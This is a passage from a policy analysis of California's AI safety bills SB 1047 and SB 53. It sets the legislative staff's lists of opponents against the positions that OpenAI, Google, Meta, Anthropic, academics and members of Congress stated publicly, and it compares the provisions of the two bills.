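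The August list places the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce on both sides. Senate staff had listed it as a supporter in May, and Assembly staff listed it as an opponent in July. It probably changed its position, and Senate staff probably then added the new one without deleting the old one. If they handled other changes the same way, an opponent that withdrew could have stayed on the list, so a name's presence there is also imperfect evidence of what an organisation thought in late August.

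Senate staff also left old cost estimates in the same analysis. The estimates covered running the Frontier Model Division and jailing people for perjury, although the Assembly had removed both from the bill nine days earlier.

### The list after the veto

The list in the Senate's final analysis, verified on 7 October, has the same 159 opponents as the August list.

Opposition had continued, but much of it was now directed at the governor. On 28 August eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill, as announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In the letter, also available as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they complained that some of the bill's requirements exceeded those of the European Union's AI Act and that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study". Four of the signatories were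 already on the Senate's list: Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, R Street and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The other four, Bay Area Council, Engine, NetChoice and TechFreedom, are not on the October list, probably because they wrote to the governor rather than the Legislature.

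## AI developers, investors and members of Congress: who opposed the bill and who was listed

Some of the best-known critics of SB 1047 are missing from the Senate's 28 August list of opponents. OpenAI, Meta and Google, three of the largest AI developers, and Andreessen Horowitz all criticised the bill in writing, but none of them is listed.

The table shows how staff classified them and two other developers, Anthropic and Microsoft, in the California State Assembly's July list, which CalMatters (2024) reproduces. None of the six is on the Assembly's June list or any Senate list.

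| Organisation | Assembly Judiciary list, 1 July | What it wrote | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition | Critical letter, 2 August | Wiener |
| Google | Oppose Unless Amended | Letter | Lawmakers |
| Meta | Concerns | Letter with "significant concerns" | Wiener |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Letter of opposition, 21 August | Wiener |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Request for changes in July, qualified support in August | Wiener, then Newsom |
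| Microsoft | Not listed | Letter, but no formal position | Lawmakers |

### Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta

Andreessen Horowitz is the only one of the six that staff listed as a full opponent in July. Its dispute with Wiener was already public. On 2 August the firm answered his letter of 1 July, calling protecting Californians "a laudable goal" but writing that the bill would hinder investment, weaken the country's lead in AI and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the industry's way (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Its reply addressed the July text, before the Assembly removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury.

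Google's position is less clear. In what appears to be the earlier text of the Assembly Judiciary analysis, staff attributed to Google the argument that developers can build in safeguards but cannot foresee every misuse, so it is unreasonable to hold them accountable for what others do. The other text omits this argument. Both list Google as a conditional opponent, so it was at least formally willing to accept an amended bill.

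Assembly staff listed Meta under "Concerns", the mildest of their critical headings, but the company's language was stronger than that suggests. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent Wiener a five-page letter, apparently in late June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta thought that the lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology. The heading may reflect how Meta described its own position, since a company can criticize a bill at length without asking anyone to vote against it. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had also come out against the bill by mid-July.

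The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI came out against the bill after the Assembly had narrowed it. Its letter to Wiener, which has "OPPOSE" in the subject line, is dated 21 August, two days after the main August amendments were in print (OpenAI, 2024).

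Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the United States needed a "clear federal framework" to keep its advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He pointed out that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", and took this as a sign that OpenAI found the bill's core requirements reasonable. That inference was weak, because a company that thinks a state shouldn't regulate something has no need to discuss a bill's details. But OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the kind of safety testing the bill required, so it was awkward for the company to call the testing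 itself a burden.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally regulate AI but doubted that it would. He noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He also cited two supporters with national security backgrounds, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the former assistant defence secretary Andrew Weber.

He responded to the warning about companies leaving by saying that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so moving a headquarters would not help. That is correct, but Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, had raised a different possibility two weeks earlier, in a letter that Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* excerpted. Lofgren thought companies might "simply not release models in California", and gave the example of Meta withholding some advanced models from Europe because of its rules. A company that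 did this could avoid some of the bill's duties, but it would give up customers in the most populous American state.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic, an AI developer that presents itself as focused on safety, never opposed the bill outright, but in July it wrote to Wiener that it could not support SB 1047 without amendments. It wanted the bill to "respect the evolving nature of risk reduction practices" and to contain fewer rigid or ambiguous rules, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. One of its main objections was that the Attorney General could sue a developer for negligence even if no disaster had happened, Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*.

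The August amendments partly addressed this objection. KQED reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the change, because the final bill still allowed penalties for a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Anthropic was one reason for the amendments, but Wiener told KQED that he had made them largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit.

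After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. He valued its transparency requirements and the incentive for companies to reduce risks, but he worried about overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting, and did not insist that the framework be SB 1047. The letter was weaker than an ordinary letter of support but much more favourable than anything OpenAI, Google or Meta had written.

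Microsoft told KQED that it had not taken a position. It preferred federal legislation but said it would keep working with Wiener. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's formal list also omits Microsoft, so staff were probably mistaken when they described the company as an opponent in one text of their analysis.

### Academics and members of Congress

Several well-known people criticised the bill in early August, while it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. CalChamber summarised three of their statements for its members on 9 August.

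The first was a commentary in Fortune on 6 August by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li called the bill "well-meaning" but expected it to harm universities, the public sector and small companies, which depend on models that others release openly. She feared that a "kill switch" would make developers reluctant to build on a model that somebody might shut down. The Assembly had already addressed this in June by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the original developer controlled. Her broader worry about open models was more reasonable, because the original developer remained responsible for many versions that others adapted and might therefore have decided not to release its model.

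Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, followed with a letter to Wiener on 7 August. She said she rarely wrote to the California Legislature but had not expected the bill to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She also complained that companies would have to follow guidance that did not exist yet. But the text that Assembly privacy staff proposed in June required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance, although they could still have been unsure what would satisfy a court.

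The third statement came from faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They objected that the bill would discourage the open releases they used in research, and that forecasts of AI risk and tests for dangerous capabilities were unscientific. The bill relied on developers to run such tests before release. Other researchers disagreed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill.

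In the same article, CalChamber wrote that the bill required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training, but Wiener had already replaced that requirement in April.

More members of Congress objected to the bill over the next ten days. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August, according to a footnote in a letter to Newsom from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. Khanna agreed that AI needed legislation but thought this bill would be ineffective and punish small businesses and individual entrepreneurs.

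On 15 August Lofgren, Khanna and six other California Democrats (Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa) wrote to Newsom. Brice reported that they urged him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Wiener was expected to run for Pelosi's seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter, though this doesn't show that the potential race influenced Pelosi's view.

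Some members of Congress kept objecting after the Assembly had narrowed the bill. In a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August, they pointed to existing federal work on AI risks. House Science Committee Democrats published the letter.

Staff listed none of these academics or members of Congress as opponents.

### Why these opponents are missing

Timing explains some of the absences from the Assembly's July list, because OpenAI, Li and the members of Congress all made their statements after staff had filed it. It is a poor explanation for absences from the Senate lists. Senate staff verified the names on 28 August, a week after OpenAI's letter, and again on 7 October, but neither list includes OpenAI.

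The choice of recipient probably mattered more. OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic sent its August letter to Newsom, and the members of Congress wrote to Wiener, Newsom and Rivas. Li published her objections in a magazine. By 21 August SB 1047 had also passed its last committee, so there was no hearing left for which OpenAI could submit a letter. A letter sent only to Wiener's office, rather than through the Legislature's portal, might never have reached the consultant who compiled the Senate's list.

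Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are different, because Assembly staff had recorded all three by 1 July. Google and Meta may be missing from the Senate's list because it had no heading for conditional opposition or concerns. Assembly staff had listed Andreessen Horowitz as a full opponent, so the most likely explanation for its absence is that it sent its letter only to the Assembly.

Some companies may also have relied on trade associations. The Nation (2024) reported on 15 August that no major AI company supported the bill. Google and Meta had taken "unusually strong positions" against it, while others let trade associations speak for them or asked for a weaker bill. Such reliance could explain OpenAI's silence before August, but not why Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were missing from the lists of opponents, since all three wrote in their own names.

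Large developers had ties to the associations but did not always share their positions. Amazon, Google and Facebook (now Meta) were among the companies that backed Chamber of Progress when it launched in 2021. In July 2024 Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 outright, while Google opposed it conditionally and Meta had only registered concerns. If staff had counted the associations' backers as opponents, they would have misstated Google's and Meta's positions.

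California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter what they spent and which bills they tried to influence. These lobbying reports can show which companies were active on a bill, but not which side each company took or how much it spent on that bill, so they cannot replace a position letter.

KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct* reported that technology industry opponents had lobbied on both SB 1047 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination by AI systems. It named Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as lobbying against Bauer-Kahan's bill. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, so it probably knew how to register a position before the July hearing and either had not decided on one or preferred not to publish it.

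### SB 53, the narrower bill of 2025

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which drew much less opposition. The California State Assembly privacy committee's analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025 listed nine organisations against the bill, five opposed and four opposed unless amended. None were startups or investors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were again listed on neither side, but Anthropic and the University of California were now listed as supporters.

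| Organisation | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, Insights Association | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Opposed | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Support |

The ninth organisation, the "Business Software Association", is probably BSA the Software Alliance, which conditionally opposed SB 1047 in June 2024. If so, its listed position had hardened while CalChamber's had softened. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments were only days old. This warning doesn't apply to CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, whose joint letter discussed those amendments.

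SB 53 mainly required developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, and let them choose their own standards. It dropped most of what opponents had disliked about SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
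| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

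The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. An earlier version of SB 53 had required audits starting in 2030 and set the maximum at $10 million. Staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The joint letter from CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA was very different from their 2024 letters. The groups thanked Wiener for improving the bill and asked for specific changes, such as 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. In 2024 CalChamber had insisted that no clarification could repair SB 1047. It had less to object to in the narrower bill, and the remaining disagreements were easier to settle by amendment.

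The three associations still argued that the law should cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Wiener had instead raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This spared smaller developers most of the duties and may help explain why no startups appeared on the list.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and noted that it and other leading developers already followed similar practices. Anthropic would therefore have had to change fairly little under the bill, while competitors would have found it harder to cut back on safety work. Like OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic preferred federal regulation, but it did not think California should wait for it.

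Newsom's involvement probably also made opponents more willing to negotiate, because it gave them less reason to hope he would veto SB 53 as he had SB 1047. After that veto, he had commissioned a report on regulating advanced AI models, and SB 53 followed some of its recommendations. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the three leaders of the group that wrote the report. One of SB 53's sponsors said that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.
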